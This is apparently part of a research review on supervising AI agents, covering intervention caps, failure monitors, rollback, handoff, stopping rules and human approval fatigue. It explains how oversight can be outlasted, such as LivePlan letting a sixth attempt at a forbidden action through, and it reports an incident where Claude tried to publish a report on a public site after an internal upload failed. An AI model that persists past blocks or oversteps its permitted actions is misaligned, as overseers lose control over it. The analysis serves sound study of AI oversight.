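In their experiment with a failure-predicting critic, Vasudev and colleagues allowed up to three interventions in a run of up to 15 actions. Runs often reached this cap, including 78 of the runs in one set of 100 HotPotQA questions with Qwen-3-8B. One intervention often triggered the next, as in the *Roseanne* run.

No other cap seems clearly better. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, the agent had the answer, "gweilo", immediately, but after three interventions it answered in Chinese characters and failed. A lower cap might have saved that run, but even a cap of one would not have saved another, in which the agent was asked whether two novelists had each published more than 15 bestsellers. A single intervention led it to submit a line of code instead of "yes". A lower cap might also have prevented both of the rescues that Vasudev and colleagues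 describe, because the agent found the right answer only after three interventions.

The intervention counts call for some caution because one table gives MiniMax-M2.1 an average of 3.1 interventions per task, which is above the stated cap.

LivePlan has no cap on interventions per run, but it may block at most five proposed actions in a row. After that, the agent's next action goes ahead with advice attached, even if it breaks a rule that would normally block it. The count then returns to zero, so LivePlan could in principle reject five of every six proposals for an entire run.

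LivePlan's five-step cooldown applies only to advice written by the language model. During the cooldown, the agent receives a stock message instead. As published, the algorithm counts only executed steps towards the cooldown. Blocked steps are never executed, so at most one of five consecutive blocks can come with advice written for the situation. An agent that ignores the first rejection gets only stock messages for the next four, when it probably most needs specific advice.

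Liu and colleagues report that some agents ignored or couldn't follow the advice and repeated the blocked behaviour once the cap was reached. The share of runs whose final record contained the kinds of behaviour LivePlan can block fell from 56% without LivePlan to 34% with it on SWE-bench Pro, and from 40% to 14% on SWE-bench Verified. Letting the agent through was sometimes right, because a cap gives it a way past a rule that doesn't fit the task. Among the runs LivePlan rescued, 72 had skipped or misordered a phase of the work at some point, and in 35 of these the repair passed even though the violation was still there at the end.

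AgentTether combines several limits. It allows up to three new attempts at a failed task. Within an attempt, it can add a correction to the result of a tool call, or intercept the agent's text and send the agent back to work with an inserted message. It has a cooldown between interventions and a cap on how often it may send the agent back, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues give neither number. Reminders about unfinished corrections start only after five steps and five tool calls, and stop after three in a run. AgentTether stops intervening once the agent has completed all the expected corrections.

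On 83 banking tasks that the agent had initially failed, the diagnosis alone led to 39 repairs. Adding interventions during the new attempts raised this to 49, with 13 tasks gained and 3 lost. The gained tasks had an average of 11.3 interventions, compared with 29.3 for the lost ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that repeated warnings around a required action can make an agent keep replanning instead of carrying it out.

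That may be right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference if the counts cover all attempts at a task, as "per task" suggests. By definition, all three attempts at a lost task failed, while attempts at a gained task stopped after the first success. Over three attempts, 29.3 interventions is fewer than 10 per attempt. With only three lost tasks, there is also little evidence that too many interventions caused the failures.

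### The missing experiment

None of these three studies varied its cap while keeping everything else the same, so the caps of three and five are design choices not supported by measurements.

The nearest test comes from Vasudev and colleagues, who replaced the critic with random interventions. Qwen-3-8B answered 57.0% of HotPotQA questions correctly without interventions, 48.3% with interventions at a random 20% of steps, and 41.7% at 50%. More interventions did more harm, as expected with random timing. However, the experiment varied how often the overseer tried to intervene and did not change how often it was allowed to.

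Results with the critic are less clear. Recalibration made it intervene far less often with GLM-4.7, but success with rollback hardly changed (70.3% before and 68.7% after). Raising the critic's threshold for Qwen-3-8B in steps from 0.4 to 0.9 gave success rates between 43% and 54%, with no steady trend. Changing the trigger also changes which runs the critic interrupts, so neither test isolates the effect of the number of interventions.

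A direct test would run the same tasks with the same trigger and advice, varying only the cap on interventions, for example one, three, ten and no limit. It should count recoveries and disruptions separately. It should also record the step at which each run used up its budget, because a cap could appear harmless only because few runs reached it.

### Limiting false alarms instead

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits only false alarms, not the total number of interventions. Its monitor keeps a running score of the evidence that a run is failing and stops the run when the score is high enough. The method limits the chance of ever stopping a run that would have succeeded, however many times the monitor checks it.

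The final monitor had seven rules and flagged a run at any step where at least one of them applied. One rule applied when there were at least eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps, and another when there were fewer than three edits up to eight steps earlier. A search program picked the rules from combinations of 5,356 simple conditions. It searched for a set that flagged most steps in many failed runs but fewer steps in nearly all successful ones.

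Flags are common even in healthy runs, so a single flag means little. Chen and colleagues set a reference level of 78% of steps. The evidence starts at 1 and changes after every step *s* by the factor

exp(*λX*ₛ) / (1 − *p* + *p* × exp(*λ*)),

where *X*ₛ is 1 for a flagged step and 0 otherwise, *p* is the reference level of 0.78, and *λ*, about 0.328, controls how strongly each step counts. A flagged step multiplies the evidence by 1.065 and an unflagged one by 0.768, so one quiet step cancels about four flagged ones. The monitor stops the run if the evidence reaches 100, though never before step 50.

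If 78% of steps are flagged, the evidence does not grow on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts such a game with 1 unit has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so a run with 78% or fewer of its steps flagged has at most a 1% chance of being stopped by bad luck.

With these settings, the evidence can't reach 100 before step 73, even if every step is flagged. Two of the study's example runs were stopped at step 73. In one, the agent kept retrying an edit that could not find the text it was meant to replace, and the run would have failed. In the other, the agent had already corrected a default file permission and was looking through documentation, and the run would have succeeded. The rules had flagged every step in both runs, so the evidence was identical.

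In addition to the 1%, Chen and colleagues allowed for up to 10% of successful runs being flagged more often than the reference level when they chose the rules. If the reference level is correct, the limit on false stops would be 11%. A further allowance covers the uncertainty from learning the rules on a limited number of runs. It depends on how much the learned rules change when the training runs change. It also assumes that future runs resemble past ones, which may not hold for a new model or a new kind of task.

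Only 34 of the 180 training runs succeeded. With 34 successes, the study's simplified formula gives an upper limit of about a third on the rate of false stops, at 90% confidence, even if the learned rules are perfectly stable. A meaningful guarantee would need many more successful runs.

Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 other faults from SWE-bench Lite, with an agent running on the small model Ministral 3 8B:

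| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs stopped | – | 29 of 98 |
| Successful runs stopped | – | 3 of 22 |
| Faults repaired | 22 | 19 |
| Success rate among runs left to finish | 18.33% | 21.59% |
| Tokens saved | – | 34.46% |

The false-stop rate was 13.64%, but with only 22 successful runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 35%. The agent repaired three fewer faults with the monitor, but its repair rate rose from 18.33% to 21.59% because the monitor removed many failures from the count. The main benefit was that the average number of tokens used per repaired fault fell by about 24%.

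This agent failed more than four times out of five, which favours stopping early. Chen and colleagues suggest that the same alarm could instead be used to transfer the task to a stronger model or require a different next action, but the guarantee covers only the timing of the alarm, not whether the response helps.

### When the budget runs out

After the last permitted intervention, the agent can continue unsupervised, the run can stop, or the overseer can escalate to someone with more authority or ability. Vasudev and colleagues' agents continued unsupervised, and LivePlan's agents do the same after five blocks, but for one action at a time.

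Letting the agent continue after the intervention budget runs out is reasonable when the worst outcome is a failed test, since further interruptions might only use up the remaining steps. It is dangerous when the agent can do severe harm, partly because the runs that exhaust a budget are often the ones with the most serious problems, so the cap removes supervision where it is most valuable. An agent can also get any action through by persisting. Under LivePlan's rule, a sixth attempt at a forbidden payment would succeed, whether the agent was trying to evade the overseer or merely repeating itself.

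False alarms can also use up the intervention budget on healthy runs. Suppose one check in twenty on a healthy run gives a false alarm and each alarm leads to an intervention. Over 60 checks, 58% of healthy runs would use up a budget of three interventions. If a real problem then appeared at the end of the run, the overseer could not intervene.

Stopping avoids that danger but would discard all of those healthy runs. Escalating lets them continue but takes a reviewer's time, and a trigger that exhausts the budget in more than half of healthy runs would quickly overwhelm the reviewers.

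Whether an agent that has used up its budget should continue, escalate to a reviewer or stop depends mainly on the size of the possible harm. Suppose that continuing has a 30% chance of success, worth 10 units, and a 2% chance of causing harm. Escalating raises the chance of success to 60% and prevents the harm, but the reviewer's time reduces the value by 5 units. Escalating is then worth 1 unit and stopping is worth nothing. If the harm would be a loss of 10 units, continuing is worth 2.8 units and is the best choice. If the loss would be 1,000 units, continuing is worth −17 units and is the worst choice.

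Advice and routine corrections can have a cap while blocks on irreversible actions have none. If the agent attempts a blocked action again, the overseer stops the run or refers the decision to a person. Under a single budget, the two kinds of intervention would compete. Suppose an overseer has one intervention left and 20 more opportunities to use it, each with a 1% chance of an error that does 100 units of harm unless blocked. The chance of at least one such error is 18%, so keeping the intervention is worth about 18 units. By the budget-spending rule, the overseer would have to save it for a serious error rather than make a routine correction worth 1 unit.

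## Correcting, replacing or stopping an agent

An overseer can intervene in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the agent's run they discard. They range from giving advice, which discards nothing, to stopping the agent, which abandons the task.

| Response | What survives | What it costs | Fault it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | the whole run, including the proposed action | the monitor's tokens and a longer context | a minor lapse or a missing fact |
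| Step replacement | everything except the proposed action | one extra step | a bad action that has not yet run |
| Rollback | the run up to an earlier state | saving states and redoing the discarded steps | a recent mistake with a known starting point |
| Restart | the task description, perhaps with a diagnosis | all the work so far | a wrong approach from the start, or a misleading context |
| Handoff | the files, and as much of the trajectory as the successor receives | the successor's price and the time it needs to catch up | a task beyond the agent's ability |
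| Stopping | partial results | the value of the finished task | an impossible task or a risk of serious harm |

A rollback has to restore the agent's environment as well as its context. If the overseer deletes a step from the context but leaves the file that the step created, the agent has no record of where the file came from. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, so a rollback can safely go back only as far as the last such action. A handoff comes late in the table because it discards the agent, but it can preserve more of the work than a restart.

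### Advice compared with step replacement

Cadence gives the agent advice when a run is on course and replaces the agent's step when the run is in serious trouble. To see what each response contributes, Wang and colleagues ran Cadence on mini-swe-agent with only one response available, while the monitor's verdict still set the time of the next check.

| Response at each check | Faults repaired | Checks per run | Tokens per run (millions) |
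|---|---|---|---|
| advice only | 35.00% | 6.8 | 1.11 |
| step replacement only | 38.00% | 5.7 | 0.99 |
| both | 42.33% | 5.9 | 1.03 |

Combining advice with step replacement repaired 22 more faults than advice alone and 13 more than step replacement alone. Wang and colleagues give no p-values for these gaps. Another gap in the same set of experiments, of 10 faults, had a p-value of 0.24, so the gap of 13 could be chance, but the gap of 22 is probably real.

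Replacing a step at every check did little damage, although many of the discarded steps must have been sound. In software repair, the agent can usually write another sound step. The same policy could do more harm on short tasks, where the discarded step may contain the correct answer. Advice alone used 12% more tokens than step replacement alone, partly because an agent that has already run a bad command needs more steps to clean up after it.

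Two experts also read all 246 successful runs that Cadence had supervised in the main experiment, which covered both mini-swe-agent and Moatless. They judged an intervention critical in 112 of them, because the agent was making a mistake that would probably have led to failure. The decisive intervention was step replacement in 88 of these runs and advice in 24. The unmonitored agents had failed on 90 of the 112 faults and repaired the other 22, so not all 112 successes depended on Cadence. Cadence reserves step replacement for serious mistakes, so step replacement handles most critical cases by design, and advice might have been enough for some of the 88.

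### Why repeated advice can fail

Suppose an agent decides at step 8 that a fault is in one file and spends the next 20 steps searching and editing it. Advice at step 29 to look in a different file has to outweigh everything the agent has written since step 8, because the model rereads all of it before each new step. Rolling back to step 7 or restarting removes the mistaken reasoning, while repeating the advice leaves it in place.

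Wang and colleagues' analysis of 284 failed runs fits this explanation. In 112 of them, the largest group, the agent accepted correct guidance but then strayed from it or carried out only part of it. Only 8 runs showed no visible effect from the guidance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the monitor keep a checklist of the problems it has raised and block the submission until the agent has dealt with all of them.

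Some of those 112 repairs may have been too hard for the agent. Giving the same guidance to a fresh copy of the agent would help separate the two explanations. If the copy succeeded much more often, the old context probably caused the failures.

A new agent would not have helped in some of the failed runs. The monitor misdiagnosed the fault in 76 of the 284 runs, and in another 65 it found the cause but gave vague or faulty instructions. A new agent that followed the same instructions would probably fail too.

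### Rollback with a diagnosis

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that combines rollback with a short message. When the agent skipped a phase of the work or repeated a cycle of actions, the monitor deleted the latest step and its result from the trajectory and sent the agent a message explaining what had gone wrong. When the agent stayed too long in one phase, the monitor kept the step and added advice, because no single step was clearly at fault and the history might still be useful.

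The monitor was tested on 86 faults from SWE-bench Verified on which SWE-agent had repeatedly shown such problems. Each table cell gives the result without the monitor, then with it.

| Agent's language model | Faults attempted | Share repaired | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% → 35.3% | 38.1 → 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% → 21.7% | 41.4 → 28.3 |
| Devstral-small | 46 | 10.9% → 17.8% | 99.5 → 39.6 |

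The gains amount to about ten extra repairs, and the scoring exaggerates them. Without the monitor, a fault counted as repaired only if the agent repaired it in every repeated run that showed the problem. An agent with a 50% chance of repairing a fault in each run would pass that test at most 25% of the time, but it would pass a single monitored run 50% of the time even if the monitor did nothing. The step counts avoid this bias because they are averages, though the drop in steps will look too large if the counts leave out deleted steps.

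### Resetting a conversation between agents

When several agents work together, one agent's mistake can mislead the others. Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, studied this with a detective game for two agents. One knows what the culprit looks like, the other knows what each of ten suspects looks like, and they exchange facts until the first agent accuses somebody. A monitor estimated the chance of success from how uncertain each agent was when it named a suspect, and intervened when that chance was low. With agents running on Qwen-2.5-72B, the results were:

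| Response | Games won | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|
| none | 59.8% | 23.9 |
| redo only the erring agent's step | 56.6% | 20.1 |
| restart the exchange, at most once per agent | 70.1% | 31.7 |
| restart the exchange, at most twice per agent | 72.2% | 42.5 |

Redoing one agent's step didn't help, probably because earlier false statements remained in the conversation. Barbi and colleagues examined 50 alarms in games played by another model and found false information in 48% of the exchanges. Restarting removes such statements for both agents.

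The first restart produced far more wins per added turn than the second. Allowing one restart per agent added 7.8 turns and raised the win rate by 10.3 percentage points, or about 76 turns per extra win. Allowing a second added 10.8 turns and raised the win rate by another 2.1 points, or more than 500 turns per extra win, and a gain that small could be chance. The timing of restarts also mattered. With the monitor that had performed worst in validation, agents won only 62.0% of games.

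Barbi and colleagues also tested a fishing simulation in which agents use up a shared stock. Catches can't be undone, so the overseer could reset only the latest discussion. With Qwen-1.5-110B, the share of games in which the stock survived rose from 35% to 55%. That is a difference of four games out of 20, so the result is weak evidence that partial resets work.

### What a successor inherits

A replacement agent that receives the failed agent's full trajectory knows which attempts have failed, but it has to read the whole record and may adopt the same mistaken assumption. If it receives only the files, it starts with a clear context but may repeat failed attempts or misunderstand half-finished edits. A summary is a compromise, though a failing agent may record its mistake there as a fact. Separating observations ("this test fails") from conclusions ("the fault is in this file") makes it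 easier for the replacement to recheck the conclusions.

The successor also needs some ability that the first agent lacks. In a pilot with eight decision points in ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues asked the agent's own model to repair the run. The model completed the task from up to three of those points, but there was at most one point where repair did better than simply continuing the run.

*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the value of inherited notes, from an automated research system in which one agent proposes experiments and others, called workers, carry them out. Each worker does a single task, and its findings reach later workers only through a shared document called the playbook. In a contest to train a small language model, where lower scores are better, the best score was 0.970 with the playbook and 0.994 without it. The paper attributes the gap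 to lessons that workers had to rediscover without the playbook. However, five runs of the full system, including the one that scored 0.970, also averaged 0.994, so the experiment doesn't show that the playbook helped.

Replacing an agent does not fix an error in a document that its successors also read. In AlphaLab, all agents read the same file of instructions and background knowledge on the task. AlphaLab allows two attempts to repair a failed experiment before abandoning it. If more than 40% of recent experiments have failed, a supervisor reads the error logs, looks for a common cause and corrects the shared file. It records each change so that people can trace and reverse it.

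A cluster of failures is a reasonable sign of a shared cause. If each experiment had an independent 20% chance of failing, five or more in ten would fail only about 3% of the time. But the 40% threshold can miss a shared cause. In the language-model contest, 38% of the experiments by AlphaLab's GPT-5.2 agents failed, and Hogan and colleagues blame changes in PyTorch, the software library the agents used. If those failures were spread evenly over the campaign, they would never have triggered the supervisor.

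### The correct-or-replace rule

To choose between responses, an overseer can compare their expected values:

expected value = chance of success × value of the task − cost of the response.

Suppose a correction succeeds 35% of the time and uses 0.5 units, while a handoff succeeds 60% of the time and uses 2 units. Stopping has a value of 0.

| Value of the task | Correction | Handoff | Best single response |
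|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | −1.4 | stopping |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | correction |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | either |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 | handoff |

The handoff raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points for 1.5 more units, so it is the better choice if the task is worth more than 6 units (1.5/0.25). The tokens already spent on the run don't affect the choice, since neither option can recover them.

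An overseer can also try a correction first and hand the task to a successor only if that fails. On the task worth 10 units, this approach is worth 3.0 + 0.65 × 4.0, or 5.6 units, which is more than an immediate handoff. It requires that the overseer can tell when the correction has failed and that the failed attempt leaves the successor a reasonable chance. If the successor's chance of success after a failed correction were below about 35%, an immediate handoff would be better.

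Each failed correction should lower the estimate for the next one. Suppose half of all faults respond to correction, with a 70% chance per attempt, and the other half never do. The first correction then has a 35% chance of success. If it fails, the fault is more likely to be one that correction can't fix. Another correction is worth trying as long as

chance of success × (value of the task − value of the handoff) > cost of the correction.

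On the task worth 10 units, where the handoff is worth 4, this gives:

| Failed corrections so far | Chance that the next succeeds | Expected gain from trying | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 2.1 | 0.5 | correct |
| 1 | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 | correct |
| 2 | 6% | 0.3 | 0.5 | hand off |

The chance of success falls quickly here because the two groups of faults are so different. If every attempt had a 35% chance of success regardless of the fault, the overseer would learn nothing from a failure and could keep trying.

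Maintenance engineers face a similar choice between repairing a machine and replacing it. One standard policy replaces the machine at a planned age and makes only minimal repairs before then. A minimal repair gets the machine running again but leaves it as worn as before, much as advice leaves a misleading context in place. If the failure rate after *t* hours is *a* × *t*, a repair costs *m* and a replacement costs *R*, then replacing the machine every *T* hours costs

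(*R* + *m* × *a* × *T*²/2)/*T* per hour.

This is lowest at *T* = √(2*R*/(*a* × *m*)), when the expected repairs have cost as much as one replacement. With the costs above, that is four repairs per replacement, compared with at most two corrections before a handoff. The machine policy allows more repairs because it assumes every repair works, so a repair is never evidence that the next one will fail. It also spreads the replacement cost over a long working life, whereas an agent has only one task to finish.

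Under a repair-limit policy, engineers estimate the cost of repair after each breakdown and replace the machine if the estimate exceeds a set limit. This is closer to the rule for agents because the engineers judge each fault separately, but the policy still assumes the repair will succeed.

### A live test with a stronger successor

Zhang and colleagues tested a monitor that compares expected results in this way, using 300 ALFWorld tasks it had not seen in training. After each step, the monitor could let a small agent continue, hand the rest of the task to GPT-5.4, or quit. They compared this monitor with one that acted on the predicted risk of failure and with a policy of handing off every task.

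| Policy | Tasks handed off | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| act on the risk of failure | 48% | 37% |
| compare expected results | 35% | 45% |
| always hand off | 100% | 40% |

Comparing expected results led to more completed tasks with fewer handoffs. It even outperformed handing off every task, which suggests that the small agents completed some tasks that GPT-5.4 would have failed.

On the same scale as in the earlier ALFWorld experiments, where quitting scores 0, the monitor that compared expected results scored 0.166 more per task than the one that acted on risk (95% confidence interval 0.153 to 0.176). It scored only 0.030 more than quitting every task at the start, so the risk-based monitor scored about −0.14, worse than quitting every task. These results depend heavily on the assumption that a failure subtracts as much as a success adds. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell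 how much of the gain came from better handoffs and how much from better decisions about quitting.

### Choosing among finished runs

An overseer can also let several runs finish without intervening and choose the best result, which avoids disrupting a run that is going well. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

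On SWE-bench Lite, mini-swe-agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired 17% of faults without a monitor. Three independent runs would include at least one successful repair 43% of the time, about the same as one run with Cadence, but would use four times as many tokens. With GPT-5-mini, the agent repaired 48% of faults without a monitor. Two runs would include at least one success up to 73% of the time and use 0.70 million tokens, while one run with Cadence repaired 53% of faults and used 0.46 million. Choosing among runs therefore looks more promising for agents that already succeed fairly often.

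These figures are upper limits because an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. In Vasudev and colleagues' HotPotQA experiment, a second run raised the chance of at least one success from 57% to 68%. It would have risen to 82% if the outcomes of the two runs had been independent.

The overseer also has to recognise the successful run. Barbi and colleagues note that majority voting needs at least three runs. It works best for short answers that a program can compare. AlphaLab can choose among up to 50 finished experiments because each one produces a score. When its agents ran on GPT-5.1-mini, they never calculated the score correctly, and none of their 33 experiments gave a valid result to choose from.

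Barbi and colleagues note that running several copies of an agent and choosing one result afterwards is unsuitable when actions are irreversible. For example, three runs of an agent that pays invoices could pay each invoice three times. Running the copies in isolated environments and applying only the chosen result avoids this, provided the task can be done without using the real system.

### When to stop

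A run is worth continuing only while its chance of success times the value of the task exceeds the expected cost of the remaining steps. If the task is worth 4 units and the remaining steps are expected to cost 1 unit, the overseer should stop the run once its chance of success falls below 25%, unless correcting the agent or handing off the task is worth more.

Limits on run length are easier to apply, but they make sense only if longer runs are less likely to succeed. In about 4,000 runs by two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, Liu, Chen and colleagues found that unsuccessful runs were generally longer and more repetitive. In one unsuccessful run, SWE-agent tried and failed to edit the same file 183 times before reaching its cost limit. A rule against repeated failed edits would have ended that run much earlier. Length was a poorer predictor of failure with Claude Sonnet 4, which searched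 and tested extensively even when it succeeded.

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) examines 347 runs of DunCrew, an agent system used for programming, web searches and writing documents. The runs succeeded 92.5% of the time and averaged 8.7 steps, with the longest taking over 40. Failures clustered among runs of short to medium length, so a limit on length would mostly have stopped runs that were going to succeed. A limit on consecutive exploratory steps would have had the same effect, because runs with at least three in a row succeeded 94.4% of the time.

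Deng found that only one three-step pattern, planning, exploring and then planning again, was significantly associated with failure. Even so, 35 of the 42 runs with this pattern succeeded. Stopping them all would have lost five successes for every failure it cut short, so advice is a better response. Deng's monitor, Governor, gives only advice. After it was introduced, the success rate rose by 6.2 percentage points and average token use fell by 44%, but the runs before and after involved different tasks, which may explain part of the change.

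Stopping rules for a series of runs need similar care. AlphaLab ends a campaign after 20 consecutive experiments without improvement or after 50 experiments in total. In Hogan and colleagues' tests, every campaign used its full budget, so the no-improvement rule never ended one early. A shorter limit would save more of the budget, but it could also end a campaign just before its best result.

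## Human attention as the limiting resource

An automated monitor can run as many checks as its owner will pay for. A human overseer has a fixed number of hours, reads slowly, loses time when switching between agents, and becomes less attentive when nearly everything is fine. Hiring more reviewers adds hours but helps little if they all stop paying attention.

### How many agents one person can supervise

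Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied how people control several robots at once, called the number of robots one person can handle the fan-out. Applied to AI agents, their estimate is

agents per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long an agent can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it back on course. Together they determine the fan-out, the number of agents one person can manage. If each agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 20/2 + 1, or 11, because the person has just enough time to attend to the other ten while one works.

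That requires the agents to need help one after another, at perfectly regular intervals. In practice, sometimes several need help at once and have to queue, and at other times the person has nothing to do. The table shows what happens if both times vary randomly around the same averages (with exponential distributions) and agents stop while they wait.

| Agents | Agents working at any moment | Average wait for attention | Share of the person's time taken up |
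|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.2 | 1.3 minutes | 52% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 2.2 minutes | 66% |
| 11 | 8.4 | 4.3 minutes | 84% |

Going from 8 agents to 11 adds fewer than two working agents and doubles the wait. Waiting would do more harm if agents kept making mistakes in the meantime. Switching between agents also takes time. If the person needs another 2 minutes to recall what each agent was doing, the fan-out falls from 11 to 6.

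Usage data give a rough idea of real neglect times. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds from the user's message until the agent stopped. Someone who takes equally long to read the result and reply could handle two such agents. Long turns are getting longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The OpenAI researchers who run sixteen agents at once need a neglect time fifteen times the interaction time, or half an hour for every 2 minutes of attention.

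Turn length tends to overestimate neglect time, because an agent can go wrong long before it stops. The formula also assumes that the person knows which agent needs help, so someone or something has to alert them.

### Why most alarms are false

Automated triggers can spare reviewers from reading everything, but when problems are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are bad, and a monitor flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. It flags 9 bad actions and about 50 good ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are real. A reviewer who approves every flagged action without reading it is right about 85% of the time and finishes much sooner than one who reads each action carefully.

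A better agent makes the problem worse. If only 0.1% of actions are bad, fewer than 2% of the same monitor's alarms are real.

The monitor can be set to raise fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions. The last column below applies the measured error rates to the example's assumption that 1% of actions are dangerous.

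| Filter | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| first stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 10% |
| both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 68% |

Adding the second stage makes an alarm worth reading, but lets through about two and a half times as many dangerous actions as the first stage alone. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the true rate for the two stages combined could be from about 9% to 30%.

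### Approval without reading

Without this filter, Claude Code by default asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Most of these requests are harmless, and people who see dozens of them a day stop paying close attention. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% and explains why the company made the filter the default on several plans in August.

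If 97% of commands are fine, a careful reader will approve about 97% of commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't accept everything, although many may have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach.

A controlled study provides stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for coding sessions and, partway through each, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, hardly more than the 3% of ordinary requests that users reject. The filter blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only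 6 that the filter let through.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own code. To match the filter, developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Part of the decline within sessions may also come from selection, if testers who clicked through quickly saw more requests before the dangerous one. Anthropic published these results in support of its own product decision.

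Its comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence because users chose their own settings, so those using manual approval and those using the filter may have been doing different work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the filter.

Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and 62% had either switched permission requests off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with them switched off.

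### Fewer approvals and less oversight

People approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience with Claude Code, but they interrupt it more. In its February study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. The share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% among those with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic suggests that new users have little reason to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, whereas experienced users watch the agent work and step in when necessary.

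This is a plausible account of why fewer approvals need not mean less oversight, but the interruption rate is a poor measure of how much oversight remains, because it counts interruptions per turn and turns can contain very different amounts of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each user message led to about 10 actions on average, with about 5 for novices at the task and 12 for experts. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differed in the same way, interruptions would fall from one per 100 actions to one per 133, even though the rate per turn nearly doubled. Expertise at a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code, so the calculation only shows that the rates per turn and per action can move in opposite directions.

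Users also interrupt for other reasons. They did so to give missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help to continue alone in 7%. The share of serious errors that users catch under each style of supervision matters most, but neither study measures it.

People were less involved in harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Agents made up for some of this by asking for help. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as on simple ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions cover only the problems that the agent notices.

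Reviewing plans may be a better use of attention than reviewing commands. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so plan review lets them make the kind of decision they already tend to make. One plan can also cover dozens of actions. But a sound plan doesn't rule out a dangerous step. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automated filter stopped the attempt, which nobody would have predicted from reading the original plan.

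### Why vigilance costs more as errors become rarer

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's argument about what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI system makes fewer errors, a reviewer has less to gain from looking for them, so an employer has to pay more to keep the reviewer attentive. The employer may then delay using the better system, accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

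Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out a general model that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. The AI makes an error with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, at a personal cost of *c*(*e*), and catches an error with probability *q*(*e*). The finished work is therefore correct with probability

1 − *p* × (1 − *q*(*e*)).

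The employer can't observe effort and instead pays an amount *R* for each correct result. Extra effort affects the reviewer's pay only when the AI has made an error. A reviewer who wants to maximise pay minus effort will therefore work harder until

*R* × *p* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*),

where the left side is the extra pay from a little more effort and the right side is its extra cost. With *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, the necessary payment is *R* = *e*/*p*. The table applies this to an effort of 0.8, which costs the reviewer 0.32 units whatever the AI's error rate.

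| AI error rate | Payment per correct result | Smallest loss per error that justifies the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | about 100 |
| 1% | 80 | about 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 800 | about 1,000,000 |

Each time errors become ten times rarer, the payment rises tenfold and the reviewer has a tenth as many errors to catch, so the loss per error must be a hundred times larger to justify paying for vigilance. Yin and colleagues prove that the expected payment also grows without limit as *p* approaches zero under more complicated payment rules that depend only on whether the results are correct, though it may grow more slowly.

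The paradox depends on that restriction and on the assumption that pay can't be negative. If the employer instead paid a bonus for each confirmed correction, the bonus would have to be 80 units at an error rate of 1%. The reviewer would earn it on only 0.8% of tasks, so the average cost would be 0.64 units per task. But a reward this rare may not hold anyone's attention.

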